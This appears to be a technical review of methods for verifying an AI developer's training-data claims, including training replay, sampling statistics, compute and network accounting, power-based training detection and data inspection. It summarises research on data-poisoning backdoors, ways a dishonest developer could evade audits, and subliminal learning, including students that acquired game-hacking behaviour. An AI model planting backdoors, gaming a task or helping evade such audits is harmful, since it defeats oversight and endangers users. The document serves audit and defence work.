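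The experiment made success relatively easy by targeting the 100 cases in which the model was already closest to giving the wrong answer, where a small push was enough. An auditor looking for a large amount of undeclared data does not need to detect such small pushes, so a distance rule may be adequate. The same team designed the gradient rule and the manipulation, so the rule has yet to be tested against an independent attempt to defeat it.

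*OVIG* also reports a comparison with a memory test of the kind that Choi and colleagues proposed. With Qwen3-4B, the manipulation succeeded in 86% of cases under the memory test, the same rate as with no check. This is limited evidence about the memory test, because *OVIG* used its own version, which scored ten-step segments, instead of reproducing the full protocol. Even the full protocol cannot detect small changes to the weights. The comparison does confirm that a memory test cannot replace replay when the concern is a small, deliberate change.

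Both kinds of tolerance need calibration on training that resembles the run under audit. When *OVIG* set limits using mathematics problems and applied them to honest training on general instructions, they rejected 1.1% of segments. Small error rates also add up over an audit. Without the safety margin, the highest rate of false rejections on honest steps was 0.43%. If a verifier checked 25 segments at that rate and a single failure meant rejection, about one honest developer in ten would fail.

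### Requiring an exact match

If the replay reproduces the weights bit for bit, the verifier needs no tolerance and can compare hashes. Xia and colleagues argue for requiring an exact match because a tolerance accepts a range of results, so a dishonest provider can alter the model within that range and still pass.

Exact matches require every operation to add and round in a fixed order. Xia and colleagues guaranteed this by using slower versions of the standard GPU routines. They then fine-tuned models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. They replayed 1,800 steps on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights and 300 steps on one with 14 billion, and all 2,100 matched exactly.

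The fixed order slowed down training. For the 7-billion-weight model, the whole system added 13.4% to the running time with sequences of 512 tokens, 25.9% with 1,024 and 49.9% with 2,048. Hashing and committing to the records contributed less than one percentage point of this. The system slows the provider's whole run, however few steps the auditor later replays. The auditor also needs the same type of GPU and the same software, which limits who can carry out the audit.

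In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first fully auditable open-source language model. It has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about four weeks. The researchers work at the company Gensyn, whose software produces results that are identical bit for bit on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. An auditor can therefore repeat the whole cluster's work on one machine, which does each GPU's work in turn and adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster did.

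At every step, the training program hashed the data batches, weights, optimizer state and gradients. Gensyn published these hashes along with the dataset, the code and a checkpoint from every 100 steps. The order of the data depends only on a seed and lists of the source files. One random generator chooses which source supplies the next document, a second shuffles each source's files, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. The program joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The number of GPUs affects only which GPU processes a given window, so an auditor with a single machine gets the same batches as the cluster.

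When a replayed step matches, the auditor knows that the published windows account for everything that went into it, because undeclared text would almost certainly have changed at least one bit. Donaghy and colleagues therefore believe their approach can expose backdoors planted with a few secret examples, which statistical checks would miss.

Donaghy and colleagues claim that the final hash "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared, but this depends on somebody replaying all 80,957 steps. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so it would take about 22 minutes on one of them and longer on a consumer device. Replaying the whole run would take one such GPU about three and a half years. They want to divide this work among many volunteers, but they don't report how many steps outsiders have checked. They did a partial check themselves when they restarted the run from earlier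 checkpoints after technical failures, using the hashes of the repeated steps to validate each restart.

Two features of the run also weaken it as evidence against a dishonest developer. The seed was 42 instead of a value computed from the dataset, so the replay by itself does not show that Gensyn fixed the data before training. An exact match probably reduces this concern, since substitute data would have to reproduce every bit of the weights. The library that makes the arithmetic reproducible is proprietary, so an auditor who uses it has to trust that it performs the correct operations.

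Training in a way that allows exact replay on any hardware was about five times slower on the full cluster than training with a well-optimized standard program. A developer whose main expense is computing power is unlikely to accept this. The smaller slowdown that Xia and colleagues measured is easier to justify, but they have shown it only for LoRA fine-tuning. For now, verifiers of large pretraining runs will probably have to allow some tolerance when comparing replayed results with the originals.

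### How many steps to check

Whichever acceptance rule the verifier uses, it can find a false segment only by replaying it. Suppose a run has *N* steps, *k* of them are bad, and the verifier checks *s* steps at random. The probability of choosing at least one bad step is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose *s* good steps, divided by the number of ways to choose any *s* steps. Xia and colleagues report that a verifier that checks 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of finding at least one bad step if there is only one, 23% if there are five, and 41% if there are ten.

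The actual chance of replaying a bad step is higher when checkpoints are several steps apart. To check step 19, a verifier with checkpoints every five steps must start from step 15 and also replay steps 16 to 18. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples with five bad steps, this raised the probability of replaying at least one of them from 23% to 55%.

The same formula works for segments. If a large share of the run is bad, the number of replays the verifier needs hardly depends on the run's length. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that replaying 29 random segments gives a 95% chance of finding a fabrication that covers 10% of the run's segments. With only ten draws, up to 35% of such runs should go undetected, and between 31% and 49% did in their experiments. But to have a 90% chance of finding a single bad segment, the verifier has to replay 90% of the run.

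These probabilities assume that a bad segment always fails its replay. If the tolerance is so loose that only half of the bad segments fail, the chance that 29 draws expose a 10% fabrication falls from 95% to about 77%. Tightening the tolerance can therefore improve detection as much as replaying more segments.

If a verifier cannot replay even one full segment, Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to retrain the chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier could then apply the whole procedure to these checkpoints, and repeat this until the pieces are small enough to replay. Choi and colleagues leave this idea for future work.

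### Steering the sample with training signals

Xia and colleagues tested whether an auditor can save work by concentrating on steps that look suspicious, for example because the loss jumped or the weights moved unusually far. Their auditor ranks all steps by the loss changes and weight movements in the provider's sealed records, then draws about 80% of its sample from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from the other steps.

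They compared this with uniform sampling on a 100-step run of a model with 1.5 billion weights. For each type of violation, they calculated how many steps each method must check to have at least a 90% chance of selecting a step with that violation, then timed complete audits of that size.

| Violation | Steps checked, uniform | Steps checked, steered | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
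| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 updates skipped | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Steering helped when the violation showed up in the signals. But none of the five skipped updates were among the most unusual steps, so the auditor used most of its sample on the wrong steps. The pattern was similar for a 7-billion-weight model, where the top 15% of steps included 9 of 15 steps with a raised learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. A skipped update is a small data subtraction, because the batch has no effect on the weights. The signals were therefore least useful for the violation that most resembles a false data claim.

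The savings are also optimistic because Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using their knowledge of where the bad steps were, which a real auditor would not have. The time savings can be smaller than the reduction in sample size, as in the first row, where the auditor checked 68% fewer steps but took only 49% less time. Replays of nearby steps can overlap, and checking a loss change may also require replaying the preceding segment.

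The provider also writes the records, so it can falsify them. It risks being caught if the auditor happens to replay a falsified step. In a 100-step test with the 7-billion-weight model, Xia and colleagues falsely recorded that the weights had not moved at step 35. The auditor drew ten steps, replayed the eighth of them and found a movement of about 0.085. It rejected the run after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. But plausible records can still steer the auditor away from bad segments. When Nguyen and colleagues built fabricated runs from copied training statistics, three anomaly detectors could barely distinguish them from honest runs.

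A verifier with checkpoints can reduce this problem by computing its own signals, such as the weight change over each segment or Choi and colleagues' λ. It should still draw a good part of the sample uniformly at random, so that every segment has a real chance of being replayed.

### What a match or a mismatch proves

A mismatch shows that something in the developer's record is wrong, but does not show what. The developer may have trained on other data, changed the learning rate, or edited the weights directly. Or it may have made an honest mistake, such as recording the wrong version of a software library. Before accusing the developer, a verifier should repeat the replay, ideally on the original type of hardware, and let the developer correct the settings without changing the committed data. If no plausible settings reproduce the recorded weights, wrong data or deliberate tampering becomes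 the likely explanation.

A match within the tolerance is strong evidence that the developer used the committed batches in the replayed segment, and did not add or leave out enough data to move the weights noticeably. It is weaker evidence about segments that the verifier did not replay, and how much weaker depends on the sampling formula. A match does not show whether the batches are labeled accurately.

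The verifier takes the starting checkpoint as given, so replaying a later segment does not reveal a violation in an earlier one. In the one-weight model, suppose the undeclared 5 has left the weight at 4.5 instead of 4, and the next segment consists of the example 2. The developer trains honestly on it and records 3.25. A verifier that starts from 4.5 also gets 3.25, so the second segment passes, although its weights still carry the effect of the undeclared example. The verifier would have to replay the first segment to detect the violation.

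The verifier must also check that the hash of the full state at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, to make sure the segments form a single run ending in the finished model. This takes almost no computation, so the verifier can do it for every segment, including those it never replays.

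## Looking for undeclared data

The tests of declared data require the data, so a verifier cannot apply them to a document that the developer never handed over. The verifier has to look for side effects of training on undeclared data instead, such as weights that moved too far, a replay of the training that does not reproduce the reported weights, or chip time that the declared work does not explain.

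### Extra data in a single segment

Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to only one segment of their GPT-2 run at a time, either the first, the tenth or the eighteenth. The 50% of extra web text came to about 246 million tokens, and the 5% of GitHub code to about 25 million. They compared both versions with honest training, using four random seeds.

The memory test missed both additions, but the altered segments appeared as spikes in a plot of weight changes. The verifier makes this plot by computing the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖, and then looks for segments that stand out from their neighbours.

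Extra batches add training steps, which usually move the weights further. As a rough guide, 50% more steps would move the weights 50% further if every step pointed the same way, and about 22% further if the steps pointed in random directions (the square root of 1.5 is about 1.22). Code also moves the weights in directions that web text does not, which may be why an addition of only 5% was visible.

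The normal distance changes during a run. In the GPT-2 run, the learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak, so honest segments near the end moved the weights less than those in the middle. A verifier can therefore compare a segment only with nearby ones.

Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller addition on the 70-million-weight Pythia model. They added 1/32 more text from the same source (about 65 million tokens on top of about 2 billion) to the first, 72nd or 143rd segment. By the same rough guide, this would move the weights only 1.6% to 3.1% further. They report a suspicious spike for the 72nd segment, in the middle of the run, and mention none for the first and last. Comparison with neighbours works less well at the ends, because those segments have only one neighbour.

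Replay exposed the additions in both models. It is the more reliable check, but the plot needs almost no computation and covers every segment, so a verifier can use it to decide what to replay.

### Additions that leave no spike

A spike appears only when some segments differ from the others, so a developer can avoid one by adding data to every segment. Every distance is then too large by a similar amount, and the plot has no segment without added data for comparison. Choi and colleagues' protocol therefore also replays some randomly chosen segments, however normal the plot looks, to show how far training on only the declared data would have moved the weights. If every segment contains an addition larger than the tolerance allows, the first replay will reveal it.

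A developer can also replace some declared data with an equal amount of undeclared data. The segment then has the right number of steps, and the distance may look normal. But the missing data raises λ, the memory test's limit on skipped data. A verifier would notice the rise if the model memorized its data strongly, but not if memorization was weak.

Choi and colleagues warn that such combinations might defeat checks that would catch each part separately. They also mention that false training settings could make a large weight change look ordinary. In all these cases, a replay with the declared data and settings should produce a checkpoint that differs from the recorded one, but the verifier has to pick the right segment to replay.

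Choi and colleagues admit that their defences would not detect a modest addition of undeclared data to a few segments. Such an addition changes the weights too little to cause a spike, and random replays will probably miss it. If 3 of 1,000 segments contain undeclared data, 29 random replays have only about an 8% chance of including one of them. A tighter tolerance does not improve these odds, because it applies only to the segments that are replayed.

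### Training outside the transcript

A developer can avoid altering any declared segment by doing the extra training before the recorded run starts, after it ends, or on another machine. Every segment of the transcript would then replay correctly.

Suppose the developer of the one-weight model first trains on an undeclared 8, which moves the weight from 0 to 4, and then declares 4 as its random starting point. The developer reports the rest of the run honestly. Under the seed rule, the verifier can detect the false starting point by computing the starting weight from the dataset. If the seed gives 0, the verifier can immediately reject a declared start of 4.

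A fine-tuned model starts from an already trained model, which may have been trained on undeclared data. To support a claim that only declared data was used, the verifier also needs a training transcript for that base model and for every earlier model it was built from, back to the one that started from random weights.

Undeclared training after the last checkpoint is the easiest to detect. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the verifier first checks that the transcript ends in the claimed final weights, and a matching hash rules out even one further step of training. A customer who can only query the model has to use canaries or the test of training order instead.

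The developer could train a separate model on another machine. No check on the transcript can reveal this, because the transcript is true. The verifier has to find out what the developer's other chips were used for.

### Accounting for chip time

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator of a data center uses replays of sampled workloads, measurements from the chips and code inspection to show what most of its chip time was used for. The operator then argues that the remaining time is too short for a violation.

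Accounting for a cluster's compute can rule out a large undeclared training run more easily than a small one. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the operator accounts for 95% of them, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ remain unexplained. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens needs about 2 × 10²² operations. The unexplained 5% would be enough to train that model about 77 times, but not to train a second model that needs the whole cluster for 90 days.

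Scher and Thiergart point out that limiting the connections between chips avoids this problem. A group of chips with only a slow link to the outside cannot take part in a larger parallel run, even if the operator has explained little of what the group does.

The accounts also have to be true. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a facility for inference and 20% for training, when it is using the whole facility for one training run. A developer might also present one large run as several unrelated ones. It could also disguise the results of an undeclared run as ordinary outside data and use them in a declared run.

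*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes pairing each AI chip with a protected processor that would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. The next processor would add its own share and pass the receipt on. Receipts could also contain hashes of the data, so that an auditor could trace the final weights back to their random initialization and see everything that had contributed. An auditor who found only hashes from known, audited datasets would have direct evidence, unavailable from any test on a transcript, that no other data was used. However, every chip involved needs the special processor, and the verifier has to trust it.

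### Accounting for network traffic

Rival states may never agree on a chip that both of them trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a system that does without one and that operators could add to existing data centers. It builds on the proposal to fingerprint all traffic in and out of a cluster, and works as follows:

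1. Inspectors enclose a group of servers in a guarded perimeter, where every link to the outside passes through a network tap.
2. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or keeps it reproducible.
3. The developer writes a manifest of what each stretch of traffic was, for instance a file download or a model's answer to a prompt.
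4. The verifier later picks stretches at random, and the developer loads them into an isolated set of computers inside the facility.
5. Computers that different parties supplied check the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, rerun the computation, and compare their verdicts. Only a short result leaves the facility.

The goal is for the declared work to explain almost everything that leaves the servers. For a training run, the taps would also record the training data entering them. If the developer fetched undeclared documents, the taps would record their hashes, and the developer would have to misdescribe the documents in the manifest. The verifier would catch the lie if it picked that part of the run to check.

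The undeclared data might already be on the servers when the taps start recording. Cankaya therefore includes memory wiping, in which the verifier fills the memory and disks with random numbers and then asks for the contents of random positions under a time limit. A machine that still held other data would not have room for all the numbers and would have to fetch some from elsewhere, which takes longer. Cankaya expects the procedure to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for the disks.

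Training is harder to monitor in this way than inference. For inference, a perimeter can contain as few as several hundred chips, because they exchange little with the outside except prompts and answers. In a large training run, all the chips continually exchange gradients, so the perimeter might have to contain the entire cluster, or the taps would have to sample the extremely fast links inside it.

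By Cankaya's figures, 300 random checks without a fault give 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the records are false, and 3,000 lower this to 0.1%. These figures hold for a cluster of any size. In a run of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is still 260 million tokens.

Cankaya published the design to invite criticism, and several parts remain unresolved. He asks how much of the outgoing traffic developers could explain. He also proposes comparing the hardware's load with the number of tokens or gradients it produced, which would reveal hidden work on the same chips, but this relies on research that was unpublished when he wrote.

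### Recognizing training by its power use

If a developer declares that a cluster only serves finished models to customers, the verifier just needs to find out whether anyone is training there. A power meter may be enough. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that about once a second during a large training run, the chips go from intense calculation to a quieter phase in which they exchange gradients. Serving has no such regular cycle.

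The rhythm of a training run's power use drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so researchers designed a detector that follows it. On simulated power data, the detector recognized at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of measurements, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of the eight disguises they tried, only an extreme one defeated it. That disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train equally well. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector, and nobody has yet tried the detector on a real data center.

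Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real measurements, though only from a single GPU and a small model with 168 million weights. He clamped a sensor around the GPU's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained his detector only on the declared work (serving and idling) so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared serving. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median detection delay was 3 seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

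Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. According to Kimpson, two of them reached accuracies of 97% and 98%, but detection fell as low as 43% on some disguises that were missing from their examples. His own method depends instead on a clean recording of the declared work. If the operator trains a model while the verifier makes that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

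Power measurements show that training is going on, but not what data it uses. In a declared training run, undeclared batches produce the same rhythm in power use as declared ones. These methods can therefore support a claim that a cluster did no training, but the data in a declared run has to be checked another way.

### Testing for suspected data

If a verifier has copies of the documents it suspects were used, it can test for them with membership inference, subject to the error rates described earlier. If it only suspects a kind of text, such as exploit code, it can collect similar text and measure the model's loss on it at each checkpoint. If one segment of training included undeclared exploit code, the loss on the collected code should fall more during that segment than during the neighbouring ones.

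An earlier result suggests that this could work: the scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted also made their model better at papers it had never trained on. This distorts membership inference, but it helps a verifier who doesn't have the undeclared documents. Banaei and colleagues could measure the effect because they had the same run without the insertions. An auditor can produce such a comparison for one segment by replaying it on the declared data. If the recorded checkpoint predicts code better than the replayed one, and predicts everything else equally well, the developer probably added code. The same comparison could help explain a failed replay.

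The method depends on the verifier correctly guessing what kind of data was left undeclared. A verifier that tests for code will learn nothing about undeclared medical records. Declared data of the same kind also makes the result harder to interpret, since a model that trains on a lot of declared code improves at code anyway.

Undeclared fine-tuning on a narrow topic should be easier to characterize than additions scattered over a long run, if the verifier has the weights from before and after the fine-tuning. Any difference between the two models comes from that training. The verifier can run both models on a wide range of texts and see where their losses differ most. A narrow dataset should produce large differences on a few topics and small ones elsewhere.

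Identifying the undeclared documents from the weights is much harder. In the earlier one-weight example, the replay ended at 4 and the recorded weight was 4.5. One step on the example 5 would explain the gap, but so would a step on 4.4 followed by one on 4.8. A model with millions of weights gives the verifier far more evidence, because a candidate dataset has to explain the change in every weight. But each checkpoint contains only the sum of many thousands of updates. The verifier can more realistically test a suspected text by training on it and checking whether the weights move in the direction of the unexplained gap.

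### How small an addition can matter

The amount of undeclared data a developer would need to add depends on the purpose. A backdoor takes much less data than a broad new ability, which a model probably can't acquire from a few hundred documents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The trigger raised the perplexity of the output (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) by more than 200, and an increase of 50 is already noticeable damage.

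The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The documents' share of the data hardly mattered compared with their number. Souly and colleagues note that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the dilution. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning and for a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor.

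Souly and colleagues considered outsiders who plant documents on the public web. Such documents would be part of the declared dataset, and finding them means inspecting its content. But if a developer added 250 undeclared documents of its own, the effect on the model would be the same.

Later tests qualify the result without overturning it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that carry out commands on a computer, and poisoned only the first stage of training. With 0.1% poisoned data in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a model with 4 billion weights ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests that contained the trigger. The rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. A less natural trigger worked only 10.5% of the time even in the largest model. The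 0.1% dose, 100 million tokens, is far larger than Souly and colleagues' dose, but the largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

Ordinary tests of the models' behaviour did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger.

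Other kinds of influence seem to fade more than backdoors do. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted comments to make models favour one answer over another. When the comments made up 0.001% of tokens, a model with 65 million weights shifted by 3 percentage points, and at 0.1% it shifted by 18.6. After instruction tuning, the 65-million-weight model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. Instruction tuning may affect a general preference more than a backdoor because ordinary prompts bring out the preference but do not contain the backdoor's trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed, so the figure of 250 documents may not apply to every training run.

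The figure of 420,000 tokens is rough, but it is far below what most of the checks have detected and less than a single batch of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. The table compares it with the additions and changes that researchers have tested. Some checks may have lower limits than the table shows, since nobody has tried smaller amounts.

| Check | Result for undeclared or altered data | Compared with 420,000 tokens |
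|---|---|---|
| Memory test on declared data, GPT-2 | Missed 246 million added tokens | 585 times as much |
| Weight-change plot and replay, GPT-2 | Detected 25 million added tokens of code | 59 times as much |
| Replay, Pythia with 70 million weights | Detected 65 million added tokens of similar text | 156 times as much |
| Gradient comparison after a one-step replay, from *OVIG* | Detected one changed token, in fine-tuning of a small part of the model | Far less |
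| Exact replay | Should detect any change to the data in a replayed step | Far less |

Accounting for chip time cannot rule out training on such a small amount of data. Training a model with 13 billion weights on 420,000 tokens takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one chip in the imaginary cluster can do in about 80 seconds. That is about a billionth of what the cluster does in 90 days. Kimpson's current sensor detected episodes of this length, but only on a GPU that was supposed to be serving customers.

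Network monitoring has a similar limit. Cankaya thinks keeping secret channels below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second and 17 bits per token, it would take about 140 years to bring in a hidden dataset of 260 billion tokens, but only two hours to bring in 420,000 tokens.

Exact replay is therefore the most promising check for additions of this size within a declared run, but its success depends on how the documents are spread across the run. Suppose a run of 260 billion tokens has 130 segments and the developer has scattered 250 undeclared documents over it at random. Each segment contains about two of them on average. A replay with a tolerance would almost certainly miss them, but an exact replay of one random segment would have an 85% chance of exposing at least one. If all 250 were in the same segment, the chance would be less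 than 1%.

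## Checking what the committed data contains

Replay cannot expose harmful documents that a developer committed to and trained on as declared, because the record is true and only the description of the data is false. Xia and colleagues place such data outside the scope of their audit and use it as a negative control, where the audit should find nothing. Their simulated audits detected it 0% of the time, because the simulation counts only departures from the sealed record as violations.

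The developer may unknowingly describe its data falsely, for instance if outsiders planted poisoned pages in the web text it collected. Someone therefore has to examine the data itself by reading a random sample, running a classifier over the whole corpus, or searching it for known items.

### Reading a random sample

After the developer commits to the dataset, the verifier picks random positions in it. The developer hands over the documents at those positions, with Merkle proofs that they belong there, so it cannot choose to show only harmless ones. Inspectors then read the documents.

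If a share *p* of the corpus is forbidden, the chance that *n* random documents include no forbidden ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If inspectors find no forbidden documents in a sample of 3,000, the upper bound on the forbidden share is therefore about 0.1%, however large the corpus is. If they find three, the best estimate is 0.1% and the upper bound rises to about 0.26%.

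In a corpus of a billion documents, however, 0.1% is a million documents. The table shows what happens with smaller numbers.

| Forbidden documents in a billion | Chance that a sample of 3,000 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 250 | 0.075% | 12 million |

Reading 12 million documents at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, so reading a random sample offers practically no protection against one. Sampling works better for checking claims about the general make-up of the data, such as "this is web text with hardly any code".

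The bound also assumes that inspectors recognize every forbidden document they read. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. It covers only the collection the verifier samples from. A run may use some files five times and others once, so a verifier who wants the bound to apply to what the model trained on should sample from the committed training order instead of the list of files.

Sampling suspicious sources separately makes the bound more useful. If a million of the billion documents come from a hacking forum, a general sample of 3,000 will include about three of them. If a separate sample of 3,000 from the forum contains no forbidden documents, the upper bound for the whole forum would be about 1,000.

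### Classifiers and lists

A classifier can examine every document. Running one with 100 million weights over 260 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.3% of the computation needed to train a model with 13 billion weights on the same data. The difficulty is that it raises many false alarms.

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of forbidden documents and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a billion documents that include 250 forbidden ones, it flags 225 of the forbidden documents and about a million harmless ones, so only one flagged document in 4,400 is forbidden. Inspectors who read 13,300 random flagged documents still have a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden document, which is enough to refute a claim that the corpus contains none. Without the classifier, they would need to read 12 million documents for the same chance. Finding all 225 would mean reading all of the roughly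 one million flagged documents.

The 90% figure has to come from tests on known examples, and it may be far too high for unfamiliar kinds of forbidden material. The verifier should also avoid the classifier the developer used to filter the data. The developer has already removed everything that classifier flags, so running it again would find nothing, even if forbidden material remained.

A verifier with a list of specific items, such as copyrighted books, benchmark questions or known malicious programs, can search the corpus for them. Comparing hashes is fast but finds only identical copies. Searching for shared runs of, say, ten consecutive words also finds excerpts and lightly edited copies, but it returns many harmless matches from famous quotations and software licences. Both methods will usually miss translations and thorough paraphrases. But a list search can find a single document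 among a billion, while reading a random sample almost never will.

### Data that looks harmless

All three methods rely on harmful data looking harmful, which it doesn't always do. In distillation, one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher). Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that the student can pick up the teacher's preferences, and even its misaligned behaviour, from data unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

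Some of the original experiments used a fine-tuning service for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models that is no longer available. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment on models that anyone can download:

1. They made a teacher by giving a model a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love a particular animal or person.
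2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 answers.
3. They filtered out answers that were not properly formatted lists of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers to produce the student.
5. For comparison, they trained a control student on numbers from the same model without the instruction.

In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the numbers came from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump. About 78% of the student's answers to an ordinary question about its preferences named Trump, compared with about 0.06% of the control student's answers.

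The effect was weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. When the teacher's favourite animal was the elephant, dog or tiger, the Qwen student named it less often than the control student did.

Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from the control numbers, and it reached an AUC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing. A verifier would find this even harder, because it would have no control numbers to compare with.

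Traits more consequential than a fondness for pandas can spread in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. In another experiment, students trained only on number sequences from a teacher that tended to hack a game attempted to hack it in 58.3% of episodes. The paper also reports that number sequences can pass on a backdoor.

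### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues concluded that number sequences pass on a trait only if the teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both started from the same weights. Their mathematical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, training such a student on any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change, including the part that produced the trait.

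*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this condition on small models, mostly Pythia variants with 160 million weights. Some variants share their starting weights, some share the order of their training data, and some share neither. The table gives the proportion of students that assigned the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and how far those students exceeded their matched controls.

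| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Neither, and different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

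A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but without it the effect is usually tiny. The large increases in the last column are the most extreme results from thousands of runs with different training settings. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reviews the research and similarly concludes that the effect is strongest with a shared base model, but that there is decent evidence of transfer between different ones. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that a trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations, and that unrelated data mainly carries the part of this direction that is specific to one model.

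Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model. A verifier should probably assume that both kinds of fine-tuning carry the risk. The student models in these experiments started as finished models, so the results don't show how much a model can pick up from generated text in its pretraining data.

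### Declaring where generated data came from

The declaration for model-generated data must therefore include its source. Naming the generating model is not enough. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment, the teacher and the model that produced the control numbers had identical weights and differed only in the system prompt. The commitment needs to cover:

- the generating model's weights and the base model it came from;
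- the system prompt and the individual prompts;
- the sampling settings and random seeds;
- the rule for choosing which outputs to keep.

The last item matters for human-written data too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that produces similar effects by scoring existing examples on how well they agree with a prompted teacher and keeping the best matches. A model that only filters a dataset can therefore influence what a student learns from it.

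With this information, a verifier can choose documents at random and check that the declared model and prompt reproduce them. It can also read the system prompt, which would have revealed the instruction to love Donald Trump that was not visible in the numbers. If the teacher acquired its trait through fine-tuning, the prompt will look innocent, and the verifier also needs a transcript of the teacher's training. Data that a model produces or scores during the run needs the same kind of record.

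Web text from unknown models is harder to check because the developer cannot declare a source it does not know. The weak transfer between unrelated models somewhat reduces the concern. The concern is greatest when a developer trains a model on text from another model with the same base, but that is also when the developer can most easily document the source.

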